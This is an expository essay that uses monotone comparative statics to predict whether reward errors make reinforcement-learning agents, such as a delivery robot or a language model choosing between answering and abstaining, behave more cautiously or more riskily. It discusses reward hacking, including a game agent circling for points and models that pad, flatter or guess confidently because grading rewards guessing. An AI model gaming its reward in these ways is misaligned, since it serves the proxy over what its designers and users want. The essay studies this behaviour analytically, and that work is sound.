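# Predicting the direction of behavioural change from the structure of reward errors

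## What a reward error is, and what it means for behaviour to become safer

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical score, the reward. The designer writes the reward by hand or trains another program to produce it, and the result rarely matches exactly what the designer wants. A reward error is the difference between the reward an agent learns from and the reward its designer intended. Most theory about such errors concerns how much harm they can do. A narrower question is whether the form of the error alone is enough to predict if behaviour will become more cautious or more risky.

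A designer wants to give a delivery robot one point for every minute it saves and deduct 500 points if it hits someone. By mistake, the robot learns from a reward that gives more than one point per minute saved. Can we know, without training it, that it will take more risks?

In some towns, increasing the bonus for saving time makes the robot less safe. Suppose the robot can follow an empty towpath, which saves no time, or cross a crowded square, which saves four minutes but carries a 1% chance of a collision. The intended reward gives 1 point per minute saved and deducts 500 points for a collision, so the square is worth 4 − 5 = −1 points on average and the towpath 0. The towpath is therefore the better route under the intended reward, but the square scores higher once the bonus exceeds 1.25 points a minute.

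In a different town, the robot can take a pavement past a school or a footbridge with no pedestrians on it. The pavement saves no time and carries a 0.1% chance of a collision, an average penalty of half a point. The footbridge saves three minutes but uses battery charge worth four points. Under the intended reward, the pavement is worth −0.5 and the footbridge −1, so the robot takes the pavement. A bonus above roughly 1.17 points a minute makes it take the footbridge instead. The same mistake therefore causes more collisions in one town and fewer in the other, depending on whether the routes that save more time carry a higher or lower risk of collision.

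*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars. The reviewers judged that 13 of them rewarded rules of thumb for good driving, such as keeping close to the centre of the lane, as well as the outcomes that matter. One reward function penalised lane changes. The reviewers could tell from reading it, without a training run, that the penalty would discourage a car from moving to a lane farther from a pedestrian who was behaving unpredictably.

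### Rewards, policies and the form of an error

The standard model of repeated choice is the Markov decision process, or MDP. At each step the agent is in some state and takes an action, then moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on the old state and the action. Each move brings a reward. A policy π gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for every state. Following a policy produces a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, with the reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. The value of a policy, J(π), is its average return, and a policy with the highest possible value is optimal.

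An optimal policy chooses the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and continuation value. The continuation value is the expected future reward from the state an action leads to, assuming the agent chooses optimally from then on. An error in the reward for one state can therefore change behaviour in every state from which the agent can reach that state.

The true reward, r, is the intended reward, and the proxy reward is the one the agent optimises. The proxy equals r + εg, where g is the form of the error and ε is its size. For the delivery robot, g is the number of minutes saved, and ε is 0.3 if the bonus is 1.3 points instead of 1. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calls the true reward minus the proxy the "proxy gap", which is −εg in this notation.

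The value of a policy is a weighted sum of rewards, with weights that depend on how often the policy collects each one. So the error simply adds on:

J(π; r + εg) = J(π; r) + ε J(π; g)

A small result follows from this with no further assumptions. Let π be optimal for the true reward and π′ optimal for the proxy, with ε above zero. Then

J(π; r) ≥ J(π′; r)

J(π′; r) + ε J(π′; g) ≥ J(π; r) + ε J(π; g)

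Adding the two lines and cancelling gives J(π′; g) ≥ J(π; g), so an agent that fully optimises the proxy collects at least as much g as the agent its designer wanted. In both towns, the robot ends up saving more minutes. The inequality gives the direction of change in g but not in collisions, and the hard part is inferring the change in collisions from the change in g.

### Why settle for a direction

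The usual alternative is to bound the lost reward. *STARC* (2023) introduced a family of distances between reward functions that give upper and lower bounds on worst-case regret, which is roughly the most true reward an agent could lose by optimising the wrong function. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) explains that a distance near 0 means two reward functions rank policies in nearly the same order, while a distance near 1 means nearly the opposite order. Almost all pairs of reward functions have a distance close to 0.5. Computing the distance requires the environment's transition probabilities and both reward functions, which limits its practical use, since a designer who could write out the true reward would train the agent on that reward instead.

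Predicting the direction of a change takes less information than predicting its size. In the town with the square, we only need to know that the riskier route is also the faster one, not ε or the exact penalty for a collision. But the prediction is weaker, because it covers a rise in collisions from 0 to 1% as well as a rise from 0 to 50%. It even allows for no change, as when the bonus is 1.2 points and the robot stays on the towpath.

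The size of a reward error is a poor guide to its effect on behaviour. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2022) describes a small MDP with a safe action worth 0 and a risky action that wins some amount or loses 10, with equal odds. Lowering the win from 11 to 9 makes the safe action best instead of the risky one, whereas multiplying every reward by 100 doesn't change which action is best.

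Designers can often act on the direction alone. If a larger collision penalty moves the robot only towards caution, a designer who is unsure how large to make it can still choose which side to err on. Testers can also use the direction to decide where to look first. If a change that should have made the robot more careful makes it bolder, some assumption about its options was false, which is worth finding out before anyone deploys it.

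### What "safer" can mean

The simplest way to define "safer" is for the designer to write down an order of actions, for example that driving slowly is safer than driving fast. Such an order is easy to write and check, and theorems about direction need one. But the order can be wrong. A robot that crosses a six-metre road at 0.5 metres per second spends 12 seconds in traffic, while at 1.5 metres per second it spends 4. If cars arrive at random and do not brake, the slow crossing is about three times as likely to end in a collision. A robot that slows down therefore becomes safer by the designer's order, even though the harm the designer had in mind becomes more likely.

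Safety could also be measured by the probability of a named harm, which is closer to what people usually care about. But that probability depends on transition probabilities that the designer may not know. Someone also has to name the harm, and the result can depend on which harm is named, since the same reward error might lower the chance of hitting pedestrians and raise the chance of blocking an ambulance.

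The economists Pease and Whitmeyer (2023), in *Playing It Safe*, define safety without naming harms. They count one action as safer than another if the set of beliefs that favour it grows as the decision-maker becomes more risk averse. They accept that other definitions are possible, and theirs concerns the spread of payoffs, so a safer action can cause harm more often. Suppose a robot can squeeze through a gate that always scratches its casing and loses it two points, or take a road where it has a 1% chance of a wreck that loses it 300 points and otherwise comes to no harm. The gate is safer in Pease and Whitmeyer's sense because its payoff is certain and lies between the road's best and worst payoffs, even though the robot is damaged every time at the gate and only 1% of the time on the road.

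I doubt that any of these definitions suits every case. It matters more to choose one before watching the robot, because anyone who chooses afterwards can make almost any prediction come true. To predict the direction of change, we need to rank the actions beforehand, with the safest lowest. This ranking only defines which actions count as safer, so a separate argument has to connect it to actual harm.

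### Errors that change nothing

Some errors leave the optimal policies exactly where they were. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number is the obvious case. A less obvious one comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, and goes by the name of potential-based shaping. Give each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and add to the reward for moving from s to s′ the amount

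F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

If the potential is higher near the customer's door, the delivery robot gains points for approaching and loses them for backing away. Over a whole trajectory, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving only the potential of the starting state, which no action can affect, and a discounted term for the final state.

That final term has to be zero. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two end states, worth 0 and 100. If the first has a potential of 1000 and the second a potential of 10, the agent compares 1000γ with 100 + 10γ, and for any γ above 10/99 it chooses the state worth 0. Setting the potential to zero wherever a trajectory stops removes the problem.

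Ng and colleagues also showed that any change to the reward other than rescaling and shaping may alter the best policy, unless one knows more about the MDP, as one often does. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, found the full set of changes that preserve the optimal policies when the transition probabilities and discount factor are given. One such change is lowering the reward for an action that was already suboptimal. In the town with the square, for instance, rewarding speed too little doesn't change the optimal policy, because the robot already took the towpath. Another is moving reward between the possible outcomes of one action while keeping the average the same. For example, deducting five points for every trip across the square has the same effect on the optimal policy as deducting 500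 for a collision that happens on 1% of trips.

Adding a constant to the reward at every step can change behaviour when the agent controls how long the episode lasts. With no discounting, a constant c adds c times the number of steps to the return. This cancels out only if every trajectory from a given state has the same length. Knox and colleagues describe a grid world in which the agent loses one point per step until it reaches a goal. Adding 2 to each step's reward changes the −1 to +1, and every optimal policy then avoids the goal. In a discounted task that never ends, adding a constant c is a case of shaping, with Φ = −c/(1 − γ) in every state. In a task that can end, shaping requires a potential of zero at the end, and this constant potential is not zero there.

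A learned reward can easily be off by a constant at every step. A common way to learn a reward is to show people pairs of short, equally long clips of behaviour and fit a reward function whose totals explain their choices. A constant adds the same amount to both totals, so the choices carry no information about it, and the learned reward can contain any constant. Whether the agent then becomes more or less careful depends on what it does to prolong or shorten the episode.

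A related difficulty arises when people make one-off choices. *Comparative Statics for the Subjective* (2025) gives a condition under which a change in payoffs is guaranteed not to raise a person's chosen action. A change fails this condition if it raises the payoff of every action in every state, or if it lowers all of them, as taxes, subsidies and changes in wealth do.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means gaining proxy reward without achieving the intended goal. A standard example is a boat in a racing game that circled to collect power-ups instead of following the track. In language models, Wang and colleagues list padded answers and flattery among the common forms.

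Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Two reward functions are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

J(π; true) > J(π′; true) and J(π; proxy) < J(π′; proxy)

Otherwise they are unhackable. In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. A proxy that leaves out the kitchen is unhackable because it never reverses the owner's ranking of two sets of rooms, though it produces some ties. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together, which the owner would prefer.

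Their main theorem is that if the set of policies includes all stochastic ones, two reward functions can be unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them is constant. To see why, we can represent each policy by its visit counts, which are how often it takes each action in each state. Each non-constant reward function then divides the space of policies into flat, parallel layers of equal value. Unless the layers of both functions line up and rise in the same direction, some small change in policy raises value under one function and lowers it under the other. Restricting attention to nearly optimal policies does not help, because there is still room for such a change. For finite sets of policies, a useful unhackable proxy always exists, provided the policies' visit counts do not all lie on one line, a condition that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) added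 to the original theorem.

Applied to r + εg, the theorem means that nearly every error makes the proxy hackable, however small ε is. The exceptions are errors such as rescaling and shaping, which preserve the whole ranking of policies. Asking whether a reward can be hacked is therefore not very informative, and Skalse and colleagues warn that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. Their definition also doesn't specify the direction in which behaviour changes. The robot that cuts across the square and the robot that takes the footbridge both gain proxy reward and lose true reward, so both count as hacking, although one hits more people and the other fewer.

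*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a different test, which counts a policy optimised for the proxy as reward hacking only if it earns less true reward than some base policy, such as typical human driving. This test usefully ignores harmless reversals, but it measures true reward, and a policy can fall below the baseline by being too timid as well as by being reckless.

Monotone comparative statics, a branch of economics, gives conditions, such as single crossing, under which the best choice moves only one way as the objective changes. No published work seems to apply its theorems by name to reward hacking in agents that act over many steps. The closest result in economics is probably in *Robust Comparative Statics with Misspecified Bayesian Learning* (Ghosh, 2024), which finds conditions under which the long-run behaviour of a mistaken learner moves in one direction. That learner has the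 correct reward but is wrong about how the world responds to its actions. In machine learning, *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* connects errors in the world model to errors in the reward by showing how to turn any harmful reversal caused by a wrong world model into a case of reward hacking. This result concerns whether a reversal exists and does not predict which way behaviour moves. For errors in the reward, the direction therefore mostly has to come from short derivations, one case at a time.

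## When a change in the objective moves the best choice one way

Economists often want to know which way a decision will move when circumstances change, for example whether a factory will produce more when electricity gets cheaper. The traditional method is calculus. Suppose an agent picks a number x to maximise f(x, t), where t is the circumstance that changes, and call the best choice x\*(t). Then

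dx\*/dt = −f_xt / f_xx

Here f_xx is the second derivative of f in x, and f_xt is the rate at which the slope in x changes as t rises. At a rounded peak f_xx is negative, so the best choice rises with t if f_xt is positive.

Sarver (2021), in *Microeconomic Theory Lecture Notes*, explains that this formula requires a smooth function shaped like a single dome and a best choice that is not at the edge of the available range. A robot with only three speeds breaks these assumptions, because its objective has no derivative with respect to speed. Monotone comparative statics keeps only the part of the argument about f_xt and restates it without derivatives.

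### One choice, ranked from safe to risky

Suppose the delivery robot can drive at slow, medium or fast speed, which the designer has ranked from safest to riskiest. The true rewards for these speeds are 5, 6 and 4, so medium is best. One possible error adds ε × (0, 1, 2) to the three rewards, and another adds ε × (0, −3, 1).

| ε | Payoffs after adding ε × (0, 1, 2) | Best | Payoffs after adding ε × (0, −3, 1) | Best |
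|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5, 6, 4 | medium | 5, 6, 4 | medium |
| 0.5 | 5, 6.5, 5 | medium | 5, 4.5, 4.5 | slow |
| 2 | 5, 8, 8 | medium or fast | 5, 0, 6 | fast |
| 3 | 5, 9, 10 | fast | 5, −3, 7 | fast |

Both errors add the most reward to driving fast. But adding ε × (0, 1, 2) can only speed the robot up, whereas adding ε × (0, −3, 1) slows it down when ε is small and speeds it up when ε is large. Someone who knew only that the reward for fast driving was too high could not predict whether the robot would speed up or slow down.

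The property that separates the two errors is increasing differences. For a higher action x′ and a lower action x, let d(t) be the gain from choosing the higher one:

d(t) = f(x′, t) − f(x, t)

The function f has increasing differences if, for every such pair of actions, d(t) never shrinks as the parameter t rises. For example, fast might beat slow by one point at t = 0 and by three points at t = 1.

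For a proxy reward r + εg, where the parameter is ε, the gain from moving from x to x′ is

r(x′) − r(x) + ε[g(x′) − g(x)]

This difference never shrinks as ε grows if and only if g(x′) ≥ g(x). The condition doesn't involve the true reward, so the designer can check for increasing differences by looking only at the error. If the error is never lower for a riskier action than for a safer one, it tilts upward. If it is never higher for a riskier action, it tilts downward, and the same reasoning applies in reverse. The error (0, 1, 2) tilts upward, while (0, −3, 1) falls at the first step and rises at the second, so it tilts neither way.

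In these terms, the bonus for minutes saved tilts upward in the town with the towpath and the square, and downward in the town with the footbridge and the pavement. In a town with all four routes, the bonus would tilt neither way, and the designer would need to know more about the rewards to make a prediction.

### Single crossing, ties and the theorem

Increasing differences is stricter than it has to be. Suppose fast beats slow by three points and an error divides every reward by three. The lead shrinks to one point, which violates increasing differences, yet fast still wins. A weaker condition, single crossing, allows this. It holds if, for every x′ > x and t′ > t,

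f(x′, t) ≥ f(x, t) implies f(x′, t′) ≥ f(x, t′)

and the same is true with > in place of ≥. Once a higher action has caught up with a lower one, it never falls behind again. Increasing differences implies single crossing. Single crossing depends only on how the objective ranks the actions at each value of t, so it survives any rescaling, including one that changes with t.

Before stating a theorem, we need to deal with ties. At ε = 2 in the table, medium and fast are equally good under the upward tilt, so there are two best choices. The usual way to compare sets of best choices is the strong set order. A set Z is higher than a set Y if, for every y in Y and z in Z, the smaller of the two belongs to Y and the larger belongs to Z. So {medium, fast} is higher than {medium}, but {slow, fast} is neither higher nor lower than {medium}, which fits the intuition that a change from one to the other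 has no clear direction.

Milgrom and Shannon (1994), in *Monotone Comparative Statics*, generalised an earlier theorem by Donald Topkis. They showed that, for a single ordered choice, if f satisfies single crossing, the set of best choices rises with t in the strong set order.

To prove this, let x be a best choice at t and x′ a best choice at the higher value t′. If x ≤ x′, there is nothing to show, so suppose x > x′.

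- Since x is best at t, f(x, t) ≥ f(x′, t). Single crossing then gives f(x, t′) ≥ f(x′, t′), so x is also a best choice at t′.
- If x were strictly better than x′ at t, it would also be strictly better at t′, which is impossible because x′ is best there. So the two tie at t, and x′ is a best choice at t as well.

Both actions are therefore best at both parameter values, and the strong set order allows that. The proof uses no derivatives and works whether the agent has three speeds or infinitely many.

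The theorem implies that the highest and lowest best choices each rise or stay the same. An agent could still break a tie in favour of fast before the change and medium after it. Sarver rules this out with a strict version of single crossing, under which a higher action that is at least as good at t must be strictly better at t′. A reward error meets this condition if g strictly rises with each step up the ranking. An error such as (0, 1, 1) adds the same reward to medium and fast, so any tie between them remains, and two training runs could break it differently.

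*The comparative statics of persuasion* (2022) argues that economists use the strong set order mainly because it makes it easy to prove that conditions are necessary, and that its extra strength has no natural interpretation. A weaker order requires only that every old best choice has a new one at least as high, and every new one has an old one at least as low. A move from {slow, fast} to {medium, fast} is a rise in this weaker order but not in the strong one. The two orders agree when each set contains only one action.

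### When the conditions are necessary

If the robot always has the same three speeds to choose from, single crossing is sufficient but not necessary. It becomes necessary if the prediction has to hold for every possible menu of actions. One possible menu contains only x and x′, and if x′ is better than x at t but worse at t′, a robot with that menu moves down from x′ to x. A designer needs the prediction to hold for every menu when they cannot foresee which roads will be closed or which functions an operator will switch off.

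A similar result holds when the designer is unsure about the objective. Sarver considers a firm that maximises f(x, t) − px, where p is the price of each unit of x. If p could be any number, all of these objectives satisfy single crossing only if f has increasing differences. Single crossing of f alone isn't enough, because an unknown price can shift the comparison between two actions by any amount.

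Suppose an error adds less reward to a risky action x′ than to a safer action x. Then there is a true reward under which x′ beats x by less than that difference, and every other action is far worse than both. The best action under that true reward is x′, but the error makes the agent choose x instead. So a designer who knows nothing about the true reward can be sure that an error will never make the agent more careful only if the error adds at least as much reward to each riskier action as to any safer one.

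Designers usually know something about the true reward, which lets them tolerate a less regular error. Under the true reward in the speed example, medium beats slow by one point. An error that lowers medium relative to slow by half a point cannot make slow the best choice, even though it goes against the predicted direction at that step. *The preference lattice* (Curello and Sinander, 2019) considers an analyst with partial knowledge, who knows only that an agent's preferences belong to some set. When the whole set shifts towards favouring higher actions, the range of choices that might be best also shifts upward, in a weakened form of the strong set order.

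### A weaker condition for menus without gaps

Some pairs of actions don't matter because the agent would never end up choosing between them. Suppose a robot decides how many hours to work, up to three. It earns 1 point in the first hour, loses 3 in the second and earns 4 in the third, with a discount factor of γ per hour. The totals are

- no hours: 0
- one hour: 1
- two hours: 1 − 3γ
- three hours: 1 − 3γ + 4γ²

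One hour is best if γ is below 0.75 and three hours if it is above, so a more patient robot works longer. Single crossing still fails, because working two hours beats not working at γ = 0.2, where it is worth 0.4, but not at γ = 0.5, where it is worth −0.5. This reversal does not affect the best choice, because one hour is better than two at any γ above zero.

*Comparative Statics, Informativeness, and the Interval Dominance Order* (Quah and Strulovici, 2009) introduced interval dominance, a condition that excludes such pairs. We compare a higher action x′ with a lower action x only if x′ is at least as good as everything between them under the original objective. For those pairs, the requirement is the same as for single crossing. In the example, we can skip the comparison between two hours and none, because one hour lies between them and is better than two.

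They proved that interval dominance makes the best choice rise on every menu without gaps, and that the converse holds under a mild technical assumption. They also used it to show that a lower discount rate never makes the optimal stopping time earlier, whatever the pattern of gains and losses. The same reasoning covers a reward error that overvalues later hours by a growing factor, because this affects the totals in the same way as raising the discount factor γ.

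Unlike single crossing, the weaker condition does not guarantee which way the best choice moves when there is a gap in the available options. If a shift had to last either two hours or none, making the robot more patient could change its choice from two hours to none.

*Interval Dominance based Structural Results for Markov Decision Process* (Krishnamurthy, 2023) uses a test for interval dominance that compares only neighbouring actions. Interval dominance holds if each step up the ranking gains at least α times as much under the new objective as under the old one, where α is positive and never decreases as the actions get higher. When γ rises to γ′ in the example, the values of α for the three hours are 1, γ′/γ and (γ′/γ)², which increase as required.

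### Choices with several parts

So far the agent has made one choice along one scale. But the robot might choose its speed and also decide whether to check for pedestrians before each junction. We can write this as a pair (speed, checking), where speed is 0 for slow and 1 for fast, and checking is 0 for no and 1 for yes. One pair is higher than another if it is at least as high in both parts and higher in at least one. Some pairs, such as (0, 1) and (1, 0), then have no order between them.

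The theory still applies here if the choices form a lattice, an ordered set in which any two elements have a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound. When each choice is a pair of numbers, we find the least upper bound of x and x′, written x ∨ x′, by taking the larger number in each position, and the greatest lower bound, x ∧ x′, by taking the smaller. For (0, 1) and (1, 0), these bounds are (1, 1) and (0, 0), the robot's other two options, so its four options form a lattice.

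*Monotone Comparative Statics without Lattices* (Che, Kim and Kojima, 2019) gives an example of an ordered set that is not a lattice: (0,0), (1,0), (0,1), (2,1), (1,2) and (3,3). Both (2,1) and (1,2) are above (1,0) and (0,1), but neither is below the other, so (1,0) and (0,1) have no least upper bound.

A sublattice is a subset that contains x ∨ x′ and x ∧ x′ whenever it contains x and x′. Of the robot's four options, (0, 0) and (1, 1) form a sublattice. If the robot's processor cannot handle fast driving and checking at once, the three remaining options do not form a sublattice, because they include (1, 0) and (0, 1) but not (1, 0) ∨ (0, 1) = (1, 1).

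When a choice has several parts, it also matters how those parts affect each other. The following table gives the payoffs u(speed, checking) for two robots. In both cases, the error adds 2 points to every fast option.

| Robot | Reward | u(0,0) | u(0,1) | u(1,0) | u(1,1) | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor camera | true | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | slow, checking |
| Poor camera | proxy | 0 | 3 | 4 | 3.5 | fast, no checking |
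| Good camera | true | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | slow, no checking |
| Good camera | proxy | 2 | 1 | 2.5 | 3.5 | fast, checking |

The robot with the poor camera takes blurred pictures when it drives fast. Checking raises its score by 3 points at low speed but lowers it by half a point at high speed, so when the bonus for speed makes it drive fast, it also stops checking. The robot with the good camera works on quiet streets, where people have time to step out of the way of a slow vehicle. Checking lowers its score by a point at low speed and raises it by a point at high speed, so the same bonus makes it start checking. If collisions depend more on checking than on speed, this error in the reward makes the first robot more dangerous and the second one safer.

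The error says nothing about checking, and no amount of staring at it would reveal which of these will happen. We have to know whether speed and checking reinforce each other. A function is supermodular if, for all x and x′,

f(x ∧ x′) + f(x ∨ x′) ≥ f(x) + f(x′)

For the robots, this means that checking adds at least as much reward at high speed as at low speed. With the good camera, the left side is 2 + 1.5 = 3.5 and the right side is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, so the true reward is supermodular. With the poor camera, the left side is 1.5 and the right side is 5, so it is not.

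Topkis's theorem of 1978 covers choices with any number of parts. If the choices form a lattice, and f is supermodular in x and has increasing differences in x and t, then the set of best choices rises with t in the strong set order. For the proof, again let x be best at t and x′ best at t′ > t. Then

0 ≤ f(x, t) − f(x ∧ x′, t)

≤ f(x ∨ x′, t) − f(x′, t)

≤ f(x ∨ x′, t′) − f(x′, t′)

≤ 0

The first line holds because x is best at t, the second because f is supermodular, the third because f has increasing differences, and the last because x′ is best at t′. Every quantity in the chain must therefore be zero, so x ∧ x′ is also best at t and x ∨ x′ is also best at t′, as the strong set order requires.

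The theorem also applies to the robot with the poor camera if we reverse the order of checking, so that not checking counts as higher. For this robot, speed and not checking reinforce each other, and the bonus for speed still tilts upward because it doesn't depend on checking. We can then predict that the robot will drive at least as fast as before and check no more. This order is also natural for safety, because it puts both fast driving and unchecked junctions at the risky end.

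Reversing the order of a part doesn't always remove the conflicts between parts. Suppose a choice has three parts and each makes the other two less useful. Reversing the order of one part makes it reinforce the other two, but those two still conflict with each other. No combination of reversals makes all three parts reinforce one another.

It also doesn't help if the error rewards both of two conflicting parts. Sarver gives an example with the objective

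f(x, y, t) = 3tx + (2 + t)y − (x + y)² − x² − y²

Raising t increases the reward for both x and y, but the term (x + y)² makes each less attractive when the other is high. For t between 2/5 and 4, the best choices are x = (5t − 2)/6 and y = (4 − t)/6. As t goes from 1 to 2, x rises from 1/2 to 4/3 while y falls from 1/2 to 1/3. If x is speed and y is the time spent on checks, a reward error that over-rewards both can make the robot spend less time on checks. Reversing the order of y makes the two choices reinforce each other, but then the error no longer pushes both in the same direction.

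In *A Comment on “Monotone Comparative Statics”*, Amir and Rietzke (2025) divide the process into a direct effect, which is the change in each part with the others held fixed, and an indirect effect, which comes from the parts responding to each other. Here the direct effect raises both x and y, but the higher x indirectly lowers y by more than the direct effect raises it.

### How much reinforcement the theorem needs

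Supermodularity, like increasing differences, has a weaker version that depends only on rankings. A function is quasisupermodular if f(x) ≥ f(x ∧ x′) implies f(x ∨ x′) ≥ f(x′), and the same is true with > in place of ≥. Suppose u(0,0) = 0, u(0,1) = u(1,0) = 2 and u(1,1) = 3. Checking adds 2 points at low speed and only 1 at high speed, so u is not supermodular, but the change is positive at both speeds, so u is quasisupermodular. When a choice has only one part, every function is quasisupermodular, so the condition didn't come up earlier.

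Milgrom and Shannon's full theorem is that the set of best choices rises with both the parameter and the menu if and only if f is quasisupermodular in x and satisfies single crossing in x and t. A menu rises, for instance, when an engineer disables the slowest speed. As before, the conditions are necessary because the prediction has to hold for all menus. To show that quasisupermodularity is necessary, Sarver compares the menu {x ∧ x′, x} with the higher menu {x′, x ∨ x′}. If the agent picks x from the first menu, it must be willing to pick x ∨ x′ from the second, which is the definition of quasisupermodularity.

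To apply this theorem to a reward error, we would have to show that the true reward and the proxy are both quasisupermodular. That is awkward, because the sum of a quasisupermodular function and another function often isn't quasisupermodular. Amir and Rietzke found that to compare just two objectives, one quasisupermodular function that lies between them is enough. A function lies between them if, whenever a higher choice is at least as good as a lower one under the lower objective, it is also at least as good under the middle function, and the same holds from the middle function to the upper objective. Strict preferences must carry over in the same way. Their main example compares a firm under a tax with the same firm under a subsidy, and the function in between is the firm's profit without either.

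The function in between can be either of the two objectives. For reward errors, if the true reward is quasisupermodular and g never falls when any part of the choice rises, the best choice moves up. This holds however the parts interact in g. It also holds if the proxy is quasisupermodular and the true reward isn't. This version could be more useful in practice because a designer can inspect the proxy.

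For example, suppose the options (speed, checking) = (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) have true rewards of 2, 0, 1 and 0.5, which makes the true reward supermodular. An error adds 3 points to every option except the first, giving 2, 3, 4 and 3.5. Under this proxy, checking helps a slow robot and hurts a fast one, so the proxy is not quasisupermodular and Milgrom and Shannon's theorem doesn't apply. But the error never falls as speed or checking rises, so Amir and Rietzke's result applies. The best choice moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0), so speed rises and checking doesn't fall, as their result predicts.

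Policies that choose at random raise a different problem. One lottery ranks above another if it gives at least as high an average for every function that never falls as the choice rises. Che and colleagues use an older example to show that lotteries over choices with several parts do not form a lattice in this order. Suppose one robot picks (1, 1) or (0, 0) with equal odds, and another picks (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal odds. An equal-odds lottery between (0, 0) and (1, 0) is below both robots' lotteries, and so is one between (0, 0) and (0, 1). Neither of these is below the other, and no lottery below both robots' lotteries is above both of these, so the robots' lotteries have no greatest lower bound, which a lattice requires.

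Che and colleagues proved a version of the theorem that needs only minimal upper bounds and maximal lower bounds, and there may be several of each. Any finite set with a highest and a lowest element has them. The problem is less serious for an agent that fully optimises a single choice, because a lottery can't have a higher average payoff than the best action in it. The designer can therefore ignore the lotteries and apply the original theorem to the actions. An agent that keeps randomising after training sometimes takes worse actions, so it has to be analysed separately.

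### What to check before making a prediction

To predict the direction of change from a reward error, a designer can go through four checks.

1. **Is the choice ordered?** The designer has to rank the levels of each part before seeing how the agent behaves. Reversing the order of a part is fine at this stage if it makes the parts reinforce each other.

2. **Is the set of feasible choices closed under the order's operations?** For any two choices the agent can make, it must also be able to take the higher level of each part, or the lower level of each. A fixed budget of time or effort usually prevents this, because the agent can't afford a high level of everything.

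3. **Does the error tilt in one direction?** It should never fall as any part of the choice rises, or never rise. When outcomes are uncertain, the condition has to hold for average rewards. Increasing differences survives averaging, but single crossing may not, since the sum of two functions with single crossing can lack it, as Quah and Strulovici, in *Aggregating the single crossing property*, point out. When the agent acts over many steps, the designer also has to include the error's effect on continuation values, which depends on where each action leads.

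4. **Do the parts reinforce each other?** They have to do so under the true reward or under the proxy, but not necessarily under both. If the choice has only one part, the designer can skip this check.

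## A language model that must answer or abstain

A language model often gets questions that it cannot answer reliably. It can guess or say "I don't know". This is one choice between two actions, so gaps in the available actions and conflicting parts cannot cause problems. Abstaining is the lower, safer action and answering is the higher one. This order assumes that the harm to avoid is a confident falsehood, and it would be a poor fit for someone who urgently needs a best guess.

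Suppose a right answer pays 1, abstaining pays 0 and a wrong answer pays −λ. If the model's answer has a chance p of being right, answering pays on average

p − λ(1 − p) = (1 + λ)p − λ

The model should therefore answer only if p is above λ/(1 + λ).

| Penalty λ | Answer only if p is above | Average payoff from answering at p = 0.6 | At p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
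| 3 | 0.75 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −3 | −1 |

With λ = 9, one wrong answer cancels nine right ones, so a model that is right nine times in ten breaks even.

The payoff from answering rises with p at rate 1 + λ and falls with λ at rate 1 − p. Once answering is at least as good as abstaining, it stays so if p rises or λ falls, which is the single-crossing property in both variables. The Milgrom–Shannon theorem then implies that a penalty set too low can turn abstentions into answers but never the reverse. The reward error also shows this. If the designer intends a penalty of λ\* but trains with a smaller λ, the error adds (λ\* − λ)(1 − p) to the reward for answering and nothing to the reward for abstaining. This favours answering on every question, so the designer can predict more guessing without knowing p.

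The size of the change does depend on p. If the designer intends λ = 9 but uses 3, the model's behaviour changes only on questions with p between 0.75 and 0.9, so a model whose p is either 0.99 or 0.3 on each question behaves as intended. An error of a given size in λ also shifts the threshold more when λ is small. Increasing λ from 0 to 1 raises the threshold by 50 percentage points, while increasing it from 9 to 10 raises the threshold by less than one.

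### Grading without a penalty

Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for anything else (λ = 0), so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models state plausible falsehoods because training and evaluation reward guessing, much as exams reward students who guess on hard questions. In a talk of the same title about this work, Vempala proposed fixing this by giving errors a negative score and expressions of uncertainty a score of zero.

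Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TruthRL*, tested this by training the same models on two rewards that differ only in the value for abstaining. Both give 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. The binary reward gives −1 for abstaining, while the ternary reward gives 0. Adding 1 to the binary values and halving them gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or abstaining, so the binary reward is equivalent to λ = 0. Adding the constant does not change the incentives here because every question involves exactly one choice. The ternary reward is λ = 1, with a threshold of one half.

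The table gives averages over four question-answering benchmarks, with and without retrieved documents for the model to consult. Each abstention rate is 100% minus the percentages of right and wrong answers.

| Model | Documents | Binary: right / wrong / abstained (%) | Ternary: right / wrong / abstained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | no | 36.7 / 63.3 / 0.0 | 31.0 / 20.5 / 48.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | yes | 52.2 / 47.7 / 0.1 | 44.4 / 18.8 / 36.8 |
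| Qwen 2.5 7B | no | 28.6 / 70.6 / 0.8 | 18.6 / 12.9 / 68.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | yes | 47.9 / 50.1 / 2.0 | 37.6 / 14.6 / 47.8 |

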